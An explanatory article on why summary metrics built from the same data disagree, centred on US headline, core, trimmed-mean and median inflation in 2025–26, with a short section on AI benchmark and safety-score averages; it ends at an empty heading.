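# Choosing which aggregate metric to trust when its components or variants disagree

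## How two summaries of the same data come to disagree

An aggregate metric combines many measurements into one number. The inflation rate summarizes the prices of thousands of goods and services, and an AI model's average score summarizes its results on many tests. Whoever builds the metric has to choose which measurements to include, how much each one counts and how to combine them. Two analysts can make these choices differently, each with good reasons, and find that one figure rises while the other falls. Anyone who acts on the figures then has to judge which one better shows the underlying change, meaning the part of a movement that will probably last.

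In September 2026, two measures of US inflation disagreed even though both came from the same price data, the index of personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.1% over the previous twelve months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's trimmed mean, which leaves out each month's most extreme price changes, was 2.3%. Both figures appear in the Boston Fed's *Cutting through the Noise* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2% inflation on the whole PCE index, including food and energy, as Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?* (2026) explains. Inflation on the whole index was 3.6% in September, according to Reuters' *US inflation rises further in October* (2026).

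Inflation was either close to the target or more than a point above it, depending on the measure. The gap was not limited to one month. The Dallas Fed's *Trimmed Mean PCE inflation rate* (2026) shows core inflation 0.3 percentage points above the trimmed mean in November 2025 and 1 point above it in April 2026.

A central bank has to decide which number to trust because the two call for different decisions. Higher interest rates bring inflation down by slowing borrowing and spending, which puts some people out of work, and they take many months to work. If 2.3% is the better guide, raising rates much further does damage for little gain, but if 3.1% is, waiting prolongs an overshoot that has already lasted more than five years. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) of September 16, Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said that before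 the committee can hold off, it has to be sure that underlying inflation is heading for 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed." The committee decided that inflation had not met this standard and raised its rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Officials can't observe underlying inflation directly, so they infer it from gauges like these two, and they disagree about which to rely on. *Inflation is the worst in three years* (Mena, 2026) reported that Warsh prefers trimmed averages, while the Dallas Fed's own president, Lorie Logan, cautioned against trusting their low readings.

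### The arithmetic of a gap

An aggregate is any figure that combines several series or scores, called its components. Each component's weight is its share of the total, so the weights add up to 1. In a price index the weights are shares of spending, so if households spend 8% of their money on gasoline, gasoline has a weight of 0.08. The headline figure covers every component. A narrower figure drops some components or gives them less weight. Core inflation and the trimmed mean, for example, are narrower versions of headline PCE inflation.

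Suppose an analyst divides the basket in two. Let w be the weight of the part to exclude, E the inflation rate of that part, and C the inflation rate of everything else. Headline inflation H is then the weighted average

H = wE + (1 − w)C

and subtracting C from both sides gives the gap between the headline and the narrower figure:

H − C = w(E − C)

If food and energy have a weight of 0.2 and rise 10% while the rest of the basket rises 2%, headline inflation is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6% and core inflation is 2%. The second formula gives the same gap, 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 points.

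The size of the gap therefore depends on the weight of the excluded part and on how differently its prices move from the rest. A component with a weight of 0.02 opens the same gap of 1.6 points if its price rises 80 points faster than the others. If the excluded part's prices rise at the same rate as the rest, there is no gap, however large its weight.

The formula can't show whether the movement in E will last. The gap is 1.6 points whether a frost has ruined one harvest or food prices have begun a long climb that will feed into wages and restaurant prices. An analyst who prefers C to H is assuming that the movement is temporary, as it would be after a frost. Most of the argument about narrower figures is about when that assumption is a good one.

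The formula works for any narrower figure that drops components, so it can also help explain the gap between two narrower figures. In September, headline inflation was 3.6%. Leaving out food and energy lowered the figure by 0.5 point, and trimming lowered it by 1.3 points. The 0.8-point gap between core inflation and the trimmed mean is the difference between those two reductions. It reflects price changes, mostly large increases outside food and energy, that core inflation keeps and the trimmed mean discards.

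Two figures can also disagree because they cover different spans of time. In March 2026, when energy prices jumped during the war with Iran, the Dallas Fed's tables show headline PCE inflation of 8.3% and core inflation of 3.6%, a gap of 4.7 points. Those are one-month changes at an annual rate, meaning the change over a year if every month were like that one. Over the twelve months to March, the same two indexes rose 3.5% and 3.2%, a gap of 0.3 point. If someone compares a one-month headline figure with a twelve-month core figure, most of the difference will come from the different time spans.

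### Four sources of disagreement

Two aggregates that cover the same time span can still differ in their components, weights, formula or source data. The remedy depends on which of these differs. People who disagree over components usually disagree about what the number is for, while an error in the source data can be corrected.

In the simplest case, two summaries disagree because they use different components of the data. *Core Confusion* (O'Trakoun, 2026) compares four inflation readings for March 2026, all from the PCE data: 3.5% for headline, 3.2% for core, 2.8% for the median (the price change of the category in the middle of the ranking, weighted by spending) and 2.4% for the Dallas trimmed mean. These readings can differ by more than a percentage point even if every price was measured correctly. Small changes in what to drop matter much less, at least for now. When Boston Fed economists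 recalculated the September trimmed mean in three other ways, they got between 2.3% and 2.5%, which closed at most a quarter of the gap with core inflation.

The other three sources of disagreement are easiest to see in the two main US consumer price indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index (CPI), which covers what urban households pay out of their own pockets and takes its weights from a survey of those households. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which also counts what others spend on households' behalf, such as medical care paid for by an employer or the government, and takes its weights from what businesses report selling. The two usually move together because much of the price information in the PCE index comes from the CPI, but they have diverged recently. In his September statement,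 Warsh put core PCE inflation at about 3.2% and core CPI inflation at about 2.4%.

Weights explain a good part of the disagreement. Housing makes up about 34% of the CPI and about 16% of the PCE index, according to PIMCO's *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories* (2026). If housing costs rise 2 points more slowly than everything else, they lower CPI inflation by 0.68 point and PCE inflation by 0.32 point. Something like this happened early in 2026. According to Treasury & Risk's *Tame CPI Still Spells Trouble for Fed* (2026), rents rose just 0.1% in February, the least in five years, while prices jumped for software and jewelry, which have more weight in the PCE index.

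Software is the extreme example. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) followed this category from November 2025 to March 2026, when its price index rose about 20%, an annual rate of 73%. Core PCE and core CPI use the same price series for software, but its weight is 1.2% in core PCE and 0.035% in core CPI, a ratio of 34 to 1. Software added about two-thirds of a percentage point to core PCE inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 4.4% over those months. With the CPI weight, the gap formula gives an effect on core CPI of about 0.02 percentage point, too small to show up in a published figure.

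Core CPI inflation of 2.4% in August and trimmed mean PCE inflation of 2.3% in September are only partly independent evidence that inflation is nearly under control. Both figures are low partly because they largely leave out the same increase in software prices. Software has a tiny weight in core CPI, and a price that climbs at a rate of 73% will nearly always be among the extreme changes that the Dallas Fed discards when it calculates the trimmed mean.

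Different price index formulas can give different inflation rates for the same data because people change what they buy when prices change. Suppose a household buys ten cups of coffee and ten cups of tea a week at $1 each, for $20. Coffee rises to $1.50, and the household switches to five coffees and fifteen teas. A Laspeyres index uses the old basket, which now costs $25, a rise of 25%. A Paasche index uses the new basket, which costs $22.50 and would have cost $20 before, a rise of 12.5%. A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two, √(1.25 × 1.125), which gives a rise of 18.6%.

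The CPI uses a version of the Laspeyres formula and the PCE index uses the Fisher formula, which tends to make the CPI rise faster. McCully, Moyer and Stewart measured this effect in *A Reconciliation between the Consumer Price Index and the Personal Consumption Expenditures*. From early 2002 to mid-2007, the CPI rose 0.4 point a year faster than the PCE index, and the formula accounted for almost half of the difference. Differences in weights, mainly the weight of rent, more than accounted for the rest, and were partly offset by differences in what the two indexes cover. The formula effect was therefore only a couple of tenths of a point a year. It also can't explain why the PCE measure was higher in 2026, because it tends to make the CPI higher.

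Source data can differ even where two categories have the same name. The CPI category for software and accessories includes flash drives and blank discs. The PCE category of that name contains neither, yet the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the CPI's price series for it. The mismatch mattered little until the boom in AI data centers drove up the price of memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues found that the best-selling flash drives in online shops had gone up by about 70% since November 2025. They estimate that correcting the mismatch would cut the category's contribution to core goods inflation by up to a quarter. A better-matched price series would therefore have lowered core PCE inflation without any change to its components or weights.

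### Benchmark suites and composite safety scores

Researchers who compare AI models also compress many measurements into one number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a benchmark as datasets combined with a metric that turns a model's performance on them into a single score. A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks, so its average combines scores that are already aggregates.

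One widely followed suite average is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category has a weight of 25%. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general tasks, for an overall score of 26.0.

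Mistral Large 4 averages 30.4 across the three categories other than science, so the gap formula gives 0.25 × (13.0 − 30.4), or about −4.4 points. Leaving out knowledge work instead lowers the average to 21.2. A rival model that scored 27 in every category would beat Mistral Large 4 on the full index but lose to it on the index without science. A buyer who never needs science might reasonably use the narrower index.

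The comparison with inflation begins to break down with the choice of weights. A price index takes its weights from what people spend, and statisticians can argue about how to measure spending but not about whether to use it. An AI benchmark suite has no equivalent data to set its weights. Artificial Analysis decided that coding should count for a quarter, but a third would have been no less correct. Analysts also have to choose a formula. They can, for instance, average scores or count how often one model beats another.

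The data behind an AI index can change, much as they can for a price index. Many tests need a judge to grade the answers, often another AI model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to better grading models in August, scores on its index rose slightly, though the rankings stayed largely the same. A chart that didn't account for the switch would have made unchanged models look slightly more capable.

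A composite safety score combines results from tests of dangerous behavior, much as a suite average combines results from tests of ability. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, publishes one called the Risk Index. According to its newsletter, *AISN #66*, the index averages a model's results on six tests for high-risk behaviors and runs from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The choice of weights is harder to dismiss here, because with equal weights a ten-point rise on any test raises the index by about 1.7 points, whether or not the behaviors are equally dangerous.

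## What "underlying change" means

No one can say whether 3.1% or 2.3% was the right inflation rate for September 2026 without first saying what the number is for. Calling it "core" or "underlying" inflation doesn't help much. Bryan and Cecchetti (1994), in *Measuring Core Inflation*, observed that the term core inflation was in wide use but seemed to have no clear definition. People who argue about these figures may be after any of four targets:

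- what happened to the people measured, for instance how much more households paid for what they bought
- the lasting part of the change, which will remain after passing shocks have faded
- the future value of the headline, such as inflation over the next twelve months
- the part that a decision-maker can influence, which for a central bank is the part that responds to interest rates

A temporary jump in fuel prices can make these differ. Suppose prices normally rise 2% a year. A refinery closes, and expensive fuel adds 1 point to this year's inflation. Next year the refinery reopens and fuel returns to its old price. Households paid 3% more this year, but the lasting part of the change is 2%. Headline inflation over the coming year will be about 1%, because the fall in fuel prices subtracts the point that the rise added. Most economists would leave the extra point out of the part the central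 bank can influence, because the bank can't reopen a refinery. Two analysts who agree on all these facts may still report different figures, 3% and 2%, because they define underlying change differently.

### What the inventors wanted

These targets were already in competition at a St. Louis Fed conference whose papers appeared in 1997. The New York Fed's research director, Stephen Cecchetti (1997), in *Measuring Short-Run Inflation for Central Bankers*, wanted the lasting part. Policymakers, in his view, need timely estimates of movements in the long-term trend. He treated the price change of each product i as the sum of a component P that all prices share and a component xᵢ peculiar to that product. With wᵢ as the product's weight, measured inflation is then

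Σwᵢpᵢ = P + Σwᵢxᵢ

where pᵢ is the price change of product i. Cecchetti wanted P. The last term is the error, and it consists of noise, which averages out over time, and bias, which doesn't. In their 1994 paper, he and Michael Bryan had tied the target to monetary policy more closely. They were looking for inflation caused by growth in the money supply, which they expected to persist for several years.

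Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair until 1996, wrote a commentary with the same title as Cecchetti's article, *Measuring short-run inflation for central bankers* (1997). He suggested instead judging a gauge by how well it forecasts inflation. He also thought it sensible to leave out food and energy because the Fed can't control their prices, not because those prices are volatile.

In *Measuring Inflation* (2011), James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, pointed out that the Fed can't control any other single price either. It influences only the general movement of the whole index, imprecisely and over quarters and years. This is a serious problem for Blinder's reason, which justifies dropping food and energy only if their prices respond less to interest rates than other prices do. That is a narrower claim, and economists can test it.

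Even for the index as a whole, it is hard to say how much of the change in prices to attribute to the central bank. Mark Wynne gave an example in *Measures of Underlying Inflation* (Bank for International Settlements, 1999). An oil shock lowers output, so people need less money for transactions. If the central bank leaves the money supply alone, prices rise. The central bank didn't cause that rise, but it could have prevented it by shrinking the money supply. Whether the rise counts as "monetary" inflation depends on whether the term covers only what the central bank causes or also what it could have prevented.

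Opinion about how much a central bank can influence inflation has also changed. The St. Louis Fed (2008) recounts that in 1979 the former Fed chairman Arthur Burns still blamed inflation on philosophical and political currents. By the 1980s, nearly all economists regarded the trend in inflation as a monetary phenomenon.

The target can also change which prices belong in the index. In *Commentary*, a reply to Cecchetti, Wynne (1997) noted that a cost-of-living index should count the housing services a family uses each year. An index of what money can buy should count the purchase price of the house, and probably raw material prices too. Cecchetti used only consumer prices, so his estimate of P was at best a partial measure of monetary inflation.

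### An answer that comes 18 months late

To measure the lasting part of a change, researchers use a stand-in that they can calculate only later. Cecchetti used the 36-month centred moving average of headline inflation, and the Boston Fed used the same definition in its November 2026 study of the trimmed mean. For any month, this is average inflation over a window that runs from 18 months before to 18 months after. If P(t) now stands for the price index in month t, the trend T at an annual rate is

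T(t) = [ln P(t + 18) − ln P(t − 18)] / 3

The difference between the two logarithms is approximately the percentage change in prices over three years, and dividing by 3 turns it into an annual rate. Only the prices at the two ends of the window matter, so a fuel spike that comes and goes inside the window doesn't affect the result.

The formula needs a price index from 18 months after the month being measured. With data through September 2026, the Boston Fed could calculate the trend only up to March 2025, before the recent gap between core inflation and the trimmed mean opened. The trend for September 2026 can't be calculated until the price index for March 2028 is available. An average of the most recent 36 months is available at once, but it doesn't avoid the delay because it equals the centred average for a month a year and a half ago.

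A central bank can't wait that long. Money and Banking's *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?* points out that policymakers meet every six weeks or so to set an interest rate that affects inflation 12 to 18 months later. If they waited for the centred average, their response would take effect two and a half to three years after the change it was meant to address. Core inflation and the trimmed mean are meant to estimate that average without the wait.

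The choice of three years is partly arbitrary, and Cecchetti called it an illustration, but it has some support in the data. Bryan and Cecchetti looked at 36 categories of consumer prices from 1967 to 1992 and measured how lopsided the price changes were. Price changes are lopsided when, for example, a few prices jump and no others fall to match. The lopsidedness was strong over one month and still considerable over twelve months, but it almost disappeared over 36 months. A one-year average would therefore have kept many of the shocks that researchers want to remove.

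Once each target has a measurable version, economists can test whether the same gauge does best on all of them. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie tested three targets in *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge*. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean was closer than core inflation to the 36-month average, with a typical monthly miss since 2009 of 0.07 percentage point, compared with 0.10 for core. In recent years, core inflation better predicted headline inflation over the next twelve months. To approximate the part of inflation that monetary policy can influence, they checked how closely each gauge followed the unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its estimated normal rate. The trimmed mean followed it more closely.

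*Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (Rupert, 2026) describes the trimmed mean as a more efficient estimate of the same inflation that the headline is meant to measure. That is reasonable if the target is the trend, but wrong if the target is what households paid this year, because the trimmed mean drops large price changes that are part of what they paid.

### A tariff that raises prices once

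A tariff illustrates the difference between a price level and an inflation rate. Suppose inflation is 2% a year, and a new tariff raises consumer prices by 1% in one month of year 1. After that, prices keep rising at 2% a year.

| End of year | Price level without tariff | Price level with tariff | Inflation over the year, with tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 3% |
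| 2 | 104.0 | 105.1 | 2% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 107.2 | 2% |

Inflation returns to 2% in year 2, but prices stay 1% higher than they would have been without the tariff. A household that spends $50,000 a year keeps paying about $500 a year more. In year 1, a headline figure of 3% correctly describes how much that household's prices rose, and a narrower figure of 2%, which excludes the tariff's effect, correctly describes the pace that will last. Officials can therefore be right that inflation is back to normal while shoppers are right that prices are still too high.

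The centred average is a poor stand-in for the trend in this case because it includes part of a one-time shock. The tariff raises the price level permanently, so its effect doesn't cancel inside the window as a fuel spike that reverses would. The tariff adds a third of a point to the average for three years, beginning 18 months before it takes effect.

Ordinary core inflation doesn't remove the effect of a tariff either, because it excludes only food and energy, not goods like furniture and clothing. Analysts have to estimate the tariff's effect and subtract it. In *One transitory shock after another*, Fed governor Christopher Waller (2026) defined underlying inflation as inflation without tariff effects and put it close to 2% for February 2026, when core PCE inflation was 3%. Another Fed official, in a speech that the BIS (2026) published in March, estimated that tariffs had added 0.5 to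 0.75 percentage points to inflation of about 3%, which leaves 2.25% to 2.5%. The answers differ because each depends on an estimate of what prices would have been without the tariffs, which no statistical agency can observe.

All this assumes that the tariff doesn't change the 2% rate. Suppose instead that workers see prices up 3% and win raises a percentage point larger than usual, and that businesses raise prices to cover the cost. Inflation is then 3% again in year 2, with no new tariff, so the 2% figure from year 1 understates the lasting rate by a percentage point. The year 1 price data are the same in both cases, 3% for the headline and 2% without the tariff, so no method of dropping components from that year's index could have distinguished them.

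As a Fed governor, Frederic Mishkin (2007) distinguished between first-round and second-round effects in his speech *Headline versus Core Inflation in the Conduct of Monetary Policy*. The first-round effects of an energy shock include more expensive fuel and the higher cost of everything made or moved with it. Second-round effects are changes in the inflation trend itself, which he expected to be small as long as long-run inflation expectations remained stable. An analyst who wants to know whether a shock will last therefore has to look beyond the price index to wages and expectations.

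A tariff can also raise consumer prices slowly. Fed governor Michael Barr worried that businesses might absorb part of a tariff at first, then rebuild their profit margins by raising prices later. He warned in National Mortgage News' *Fed's Barr skeptical that inflation has been tamed* that month after month of increases could convince consumers that higher inflation was permanent. Several separate shocks could have the same effect. Waller recalled that in 2021 and 2022 he at first disregarded each pandemic shock as a one-off, and inflation reached nearly 9% by one measure.

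Events in 2026 did not fit either version of the tariff story neatly. In *Monetary policy at a crossroads*, Waller (2026) reported in July that the tariffs' effect on inflation was mostly over, yet core inflation had risen from 3% in December to 3.4% in May. Wages were growing about 3.5% a year, which he considered consistent with 2% inflation because productivity was rising. Bond prices implied expected inflation of 2.1% over two years and 2.3% over five. This looks more like new shocks from energy and demand for AI equipment than like tariffs feeding into wages, but it gave no reason to expect inflation to fall soon.

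### The purchasing-power objection

Households buy food and fuel, so core inflation, which excludes them, doesn't measure any household's cost of living. Daniel Thornton measured the difference in a 2007 article for the St. Louis Fed. From November 2002 to August 2006, headline CPI inflation averaged 1.04 points a year more than core, so consumers lost about 4% more purchasing power over the period than core inflation implied. For a household whose purchases cost $50,000 a year at the start, buying the same things by the end cost roughly $2,000 a year more than core inflation implied. With the PCE index, the gap was 0.70 point a year and the extra loss was 2.7%. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on food and energy, so even headline inflation probably understated their loss.

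Mishkin accepted that households care about every price they pay and called control of headline inflation an ultimate aim of monetary policy, but he defended core inflation as a guide for decisions from one meeting to the next. Canada's central bank makes the same distinction. It targets headline inflation and uses core measures as an "operational guide" for reaching that target. On this view, core inflation doesn't need to track the cost of living, because it is meant to help predict where inflation is heading.

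To show why the choice of guide matters, Mishkin simulated a rise in the oil price of about $30 a barrel over two years. He ran the Fed's model of the economy twice with the same type of interest-rate rule, which responded to core inflation in one run and headline inflation in the other. Responding to headline pushed interest rates and unemployment markedly higher at first, and then the central bank had to reverse course. Bullard objected to simulations that feed headline inflation into a rule designed for core, because a central bank that targeted headline would choose a rule that reacted less to each movement, or would smooth the data first. His objection weakens the simulation as evidence for using core inflation, but a central bank could still overreact to a passing shock.

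Bullard also doubted that core inflation is a clean measure of the trend. When energy takes more of a household's budget, the household has less to spend on other things, which holds their prices down. Core inflation then leaves out the rising energy prices and keeps the prices under downward pressure.

Christopher Neely's *Measuring Inflation* (St. Louis Fed, 2024) offers a more modest defence of core inflation. Neely argues that a forecast should use all available information, including news about commodity supplies, rather than rely on core alone. In his view, core is better used to help locate the source of inflationary pressure. If headline inflation is below core, for example, falling food or energy prices are probably holding it down.

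Mishkin makes the stronger claim that core inflation shows roughly where headline inflation will settle. By his own account, it did this well from 1987 to 2002, when energy prices tended to return to their earlier levels and the average gap between core and headline inflation was small. After 2002 energy prices kept climbing, and headline PCE inflation averaged more than half a percentage point above core for the next five years. Thornton's figures come from that period, so they count against core inflation both as a guide to the trend and as a measure of the cost of living.

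## Ways to filter a headline figure

Core inflation, which proved a poor guide after 2002, is only one way to filter a headline figure. Economists can also drop whichever prices moved most in a given month, use the median price change, or estimate the trend with a statistical model. Each filter depends on an assumption about where the noise is. If that assumption is wrong, the filter also removes some of the underlying change.

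A made-up basket of ten items, each with a weight of 0.1, shows how far the filters can disagree. In month one the price changes, in percent and sorted from lowest to highest, are

−6, −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10

In month two they are

−2, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 13

The headline figure is the average of all ten items. For the row that excludes fuel, suppose fuel is the item that fell 6% in month one and rose 13% in month two.

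| Summary | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (all ten items) | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Without fuel | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Without the two lowest and two highest | 2.17% | 3.33% |
| Without the two lowest and three highest | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Median | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Headline inflation doubled. The two trimmed figures rose by about a half and by a third, and the other two hardly moved.

### Always excluding the same items

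Core inflation is one such filter. In the example, the price changes of the nine items other than fuel add up to 26 percentage points in month one and 27 in month two, for averages of 2.9% and 3.0%. Nearly all of the rise in headline inflation came from fuel.

Now suppose fuel was instead the item that rose 10% in month one and fell 2% in month two. Inflation without fuel then goes from 1.1% to 4.7%, a bigger rise than in the headline. The trimmed figures and the median are the same as before, because they depend only on the sizes of the price changes, not on which items they belong to.

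According to Money and Banking, an analyst who always excludes the same items wrongly assumes that those prices never carry information about the trend and that all other prices always do. The jump in software prices in early 2026 illustrates the problem with the second assumption, since core inflation kept it at full weight. Warsh told senators that excluding food and energy was "a rough swag" (quoted in Cloud Y, 2026, *Trimmed Mean as a Core Inflation Measure*).

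A fixed list has the advantage that the central bank can't adjust it after seeing the month's prices. The exact contents of the list also seem to matter less than one might expect. Continuum Economics' *Slicing and dicing US inflation* describes a San Francisco Fed version that excludes gasoline and other energy goods but keeps food, electricity and other energy services. That version covers 97.2% of spending and stood at 3.36% in May 2026, when ordinary core inflation was 3.4%.

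### Trimming each month's extremes

A trimmed mean has no fixed list. The Dallas Fed's version is the best known, and Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie, in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*, explain how the bank builds it. With the final step that turns monthly figures into an annual one, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the one-month price change for each of 177 categories of spending.
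2. Sort the categories from the largest price fall to the largest price rise.
3. Starting from the bottom, drop categories until they account for 24% of spending. Starting from the top, drop categories until they account for 31%.
4. Take the weighted average of the rest, which account for 45% of spending.
5. Compound the last twelve monthly results into a twelve-month rate.

If α is the share cut from the bottom, β the share cut from the top, and wᵢ and pᵢ the weight and price change of category i, the result for one month is

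Trimmed mean = Σwᵢpᵢ / (1 − α − β)

where the sum covers only the categories that remain. Dividing by 1 − α − β, here 0.45, makes their weights add up to 1 again.

According to Brookings, the categories the Dallas Fed dropped in February 2026 included telephone equipment, whose price fell at an annual rate of 50.8%, and moving and freight services, whose price rose at an annual rate of 384.6%. The bank sorts the categories again every month, so a category whose price jumps once is missing from only one of the twelve monthly figures, while one whose price climbs quickly every month may be missing from all twelve.

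A trimmed mean leaves out the prices that moved most in a month, on the assumption that the noise is in those prices. Rupert defends this with CPI data, in which most price changes in a month cluster together and a few lie far from the rest. In March 2026, gasoline prices rose more than 21% in a month, and the whole CPI rose at an annual rate of 12.6%, while a trimmed mean that Rupert calculated from the same data rose at 2.4%. By June energy prices were falling, and the CPI fell at an annual rate of 4.0% while the trimmed mean rose at 0.6%. Trimming lowered the figure in March and raised it in June, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it always makes inflation look milder.

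Rupert compares trimming to figure skating, where officials drop the highest and lowest judges' scores. The comparison is only partly convincing. Skating judges all score the same performance, so an extreme score is probably a mistake. Egg prices and airfares measure the same thing only if, as in Cecchetti's model, all prices share a common component and the rest is noise. An extreme price change may also be accurate, and households may pay the new price for years.

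Trimming makes the monthly figures steadier. Rupert found that the standard deviation of monthly CPI inflation was 3.4 points for the headline, 2.2 for core and 1.8 for the trimmed mean. But a steady measure doesn't necessarily track the trend, since one that always read 2% would be perfectly steady. Money and Banking compared PCE measures with the 36-month centred average from 1995 to 2024. With the latest three months of data, headline inflation typically missed that trend by more than 1.5 points, core by 0.76 and the Dallas trimmed mean by 0.63. With six months, core and the trimmed mean were about equally close. On this evidence, the trimmed mean's main advantage over core is that it needs fewer months of data to track the trend.

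### Taking the middle price change

The weighted median is the most extreme form of trimming, cutting 50% of spending from each end. To find it, an analyst sorts the categories by price change and adds up their shares of spending, starting with the lowest price change. The median is the price change of the category at which the total reaches half of all spending. Brookings explains that this category was rent in the March 2026 CPI, so median CPI inflation was the annual rate at which rent rose, 2.31%.

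In the ten-item basket, the two middle price changes are 2% and 3% in both months, so the median is 2.5% both times. If the largest increase in month two had been 50% instead of 13%, the headline would have been 7.7% and the median still 2.5%. Someone who relies on the median assumes that it matters how many prices rose faster than the middle one, but not how much faster.

The median also depends heavily on the few categories that tend to land in the middle. Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2022), in *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, tracked 183 spending categories back to 1960 and found that 71 had never been the median, whereas every category had been part of the trimmed mean at some point. A category with a large weight and slow, steady price changes, such as rent, is most likely to be the median.

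### What would make each figure right

The five summaries of month two range from 2.4% to 4.0%. The ten price changes alone aren't enough to determine which is best, because that depends on the target and on facts about the three items that rose 8%, 9% and 13%.

Households paid 4.0% more. That figure is also the best reading of the trend if the three increases are the start of a general rise in prices that will continue at the same pace. The figure without fuel, 3.0%, is right if the 13% increase came from a temporary refinery problem and the other two increases will continue. The symmetric trim, 3.33%, makes sense if the 9% and 13% increases were one-offs but the 8% increase is part of the trend.

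The median of 2.5% is a good estimate if all three large increases were one-off events, perhaps a frost, a strike and a new tax. The lopsided trim also treats them as noise and gives nearly the same figure, 2.4%, but the reason to use it is that leaving out more increases than decreases brought the gauge closer to the trend in past months.

If the three items go back to rising 2% or 3% in later months, the increases were probably accidents. A month in which those three settled down but three different items jumped would be harder to interpret. Waller makes this point with a simple economy of three goods, which Rupert discusses. Each month, one good rises 5% and the other two rise 2%, and the good that rises 5% changes from month to month. Inflation is 3% every month, but an analyst who drops the highest and lowest changes will always report 2%, because the good that rose 5% is always dropped.

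### Skewness, and why the Dallas Fed cuts more from the top

Rupert responds to Waller that an analyst can cut different amounts from the two ends. The reason has to do with how lopsided the price changes are, which statisticians call skewness. In month one, the two lowest price changes average −4%, which is 6.5 points below the median of 2.5%. The two highest average 7.5%, only 5 points above it. Price changes like these, with the longer tail at the bottom, have negative skewness. The big price falls pull the mean down to 2.0%, below the median.

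An equal cut from both ends removes more of the falls' influence than of the increases' influence, so the result is too high. In month one it is 2.17%, compared with a headline of 2.0%. If every month looked like this, the trimmed mean would overstate headline inflation permanently. Dropping a third item from the top overcorrects, giving 1.8%. But dropping two and a half, by counting the item that rose 4% at half its weight, gives

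(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + ½ × 4) / 5.5 = 2.0%

which matches the headline exactly.

The Dallas Fed did something similar with actual price data. It looked for the cut-offs that brought the trimmed mean closest to three measures of the medium-term trend in headline inflation between 1977 and 2009. Over those years, the largest price falls were usually further from the middle than the largest increases. Money and Banking attributes this to goods, whose prices rose more slowly than those of services for decades and in many cases fell. The best cut-offs were 24% from the bottom and 31% from the top, and the bank still uses them.

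The Cleveland Fed's trimmed mean for the CPI cuts 8% from each end, a lighter trim that assumes no particular skewness. Rupert found only mild negative skewness in the CPI, and over the last three years his trimmed mean averaged 3.01%, almost the same as the headline's 3.02%. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a three-year average, and those errors matter to a central bank that has to decide now.

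The ten items also illustrate what happens when skewness changes. In month two, the two highest price changes are 8.5 points above the median and the two lowest only 3.5 points below it, so skewness is positive. The cut-offs that matched month one exactly, two from the bottom and two and a half from the top, now give

(1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ½ × 8) / 5.5 = 2.9%

The headline is 4.0%. Simply cutting two from each end would have given 3.33%, which is closer. Fitting the cut-offs to month one made the gauge worse in month two. This is a problem for Rupert's answer to Waller, which works only if skewness stays roughly the same.

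### The late signal in 2021

As inflation surged after the pandemic in 2021, goods prices jumped and the long tail of price changes moved to the top of the distribution, where the Dallas Fed trimmed more. Twelve-month headline and core inflation both passed 3% in April, but the trimmed mean didn't pass 3% until November, according to Atkinson and colleagues.

Money and Banking cites Cleveland Fed estimates that, by the end of that year, the trimmed mean understated trend PCE inflation by about 0.35 percentage point and the median understated it by about 0.15. The estimates for the equivalent CPI measures were much larger, between 0.95 and 1.15 points. A symmetric trim like the Cleveland Fed's therefore does not prevent this understatement when skewness turns positive.

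Money and Banking argues that a trimmed mean is generally least accurate when the central bank most needs it. In calm periods skewness is small, so a trimmed mean has little bias. When inflation surges across many categories, there are more large price increases, and the trim removes more of them. In its view, this inaccuracy contributed to the Fed's slow response in 2021.

Positive skewness doesn't always mean that inflation is about to rise. Atkinson and colleagues note that skewness increased sharply in 2012, and that inflation then stayed near 2% or below for years. Positive skewness is more useful as a reason to distrust the trimmed mean than as a forecast.

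### Tariffs and the low readings of 2025–26

Tariffs changed the pattern again. In the years before them, many goods prices fell, offsetting the large increases that the Dallas Fed excluded from its trimmed mean. During 2025, fewer goods prices fell and more rose sharply. The gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean widened by 0.7 percentage point between December 2024 and February 2026, and goods other than food and energy accounted for 0.6 point of that.

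Skewness averaged roughly zero over the twelve months to February 2026. The cut-offs were designed for negative skewness, so even at zero skewness, the extra 7% cut from the top pulls the trimmed mean too low.

Whether this is a fault depends on what someone wants to measure. Someone who wants inflation without a one-time tariff increase may welcome its removal, but the Dallas trimmed mean doesn't remove it reliably. It will probably exclude a sofa whose price rises 10% in one month, but it may keep the sofa if the store spreads the same increase over ten months, because each monthly change is smaller. Atkinson and colleagues say this is why they never expected the trimmed mean to measure the trend without tariffs.

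They expect the problem to pass if the tariffs raise prices only once, because skewness should then return to normal. In the spring they were already watching a possible early sign of broader inflation, as large price increases had become somewhat more common among services other than housing.

### Attempts to repair the trimmed mean

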